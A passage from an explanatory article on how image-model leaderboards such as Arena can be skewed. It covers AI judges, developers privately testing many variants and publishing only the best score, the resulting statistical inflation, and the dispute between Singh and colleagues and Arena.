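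These models all date from 2024, and current ones may be considerably better. Qwen3-VL's agreement with people in the study by Guo and colleagues suggests that a recent model can judge fairly well whether an image follows an unusual request. But in 2026 general-purpose judges still often missed the structural faults in Krea's images. AI judges therefore seem more useful for checking whether an image follows the prompt than for confirming that a popular image has no defects. If developers train on a judge's verdicts, it becomes another reward model and is no longer an independent check either.

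### Private tests before a public score

Developers can also use a leaderboard to choose what to release. Google says in its account of Nano Banana's trial on Arena that teams often submit unfinished models there to get early feedback, and that they need code names because the models are still changing. When Nano Banana entered in early August 2025, its technical name, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, was already settled and the team was preparing the launch, which suggests that the main choices had been made. Google doesn't say whether it had tested other variants.

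The best evidence on testing many variants comes from chatbots. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models on the same company's text arena. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before the release of Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on that leaderboard, and they say their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

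Keeping only the best score inflates it for the same reason that the best of 20 checkpoints looks better than it is. On Arena's November 2026 image board, models with about 2,600 votes had a margin of error of 13 points, or a standard error of about 6.6. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high on average. An extra 13 points would have lifted the fourth-placed model almost level with the third.

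In its reply, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. It dismissed a figure of over 100 points because that came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It also noted that two scores Singh and colleagues had obtained for the same model, 1,069 and 1,054, were within each other's margins of error. This fairly answers the charge that the scores were inconsistent, but a developer who is allowed to publish only the higher score still gains 15 points by luck.

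Arena argues that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. If a score based on 3,000 private votes is 11 points too high and those votes stay in the calculation, 3,000 fresh votes reduce the error to 5.5 points, and 27,000 reduce it to about one. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to label the model's score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. In this example, the score would still be 6.6 points too high when the label came off. Singh and colleagues would rather Arena publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score would let readers see how strongly the developer had selected among variants.

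Private testing has a reasonable defence. The arena's operators think it is good if the tests help developers satisfy millions of people, The Decoder reported. If one variant really is more popular, releasing it benefits those users, and fresh votes will confirm its lead, though they will not show whether people outside the arena agree. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

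Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The experiment does show how much a model can gain from training on prompts like those in the test.

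There seems to be no comparable audit of an image arena. The same company runs the text and image boards, and it said in its reply that any developer may test several variants, so the same opportunity exists on the image board. Someone could also distort a board more directly by casting fraudulent votes.

An OpenAI model's image score fell 21 points between December 2025 and January 2026, and selection of the highest-scoring variant could explain only part of that fall. December's margin of error was 7 points, so even choosing the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would have inflated the score by about 8 points.
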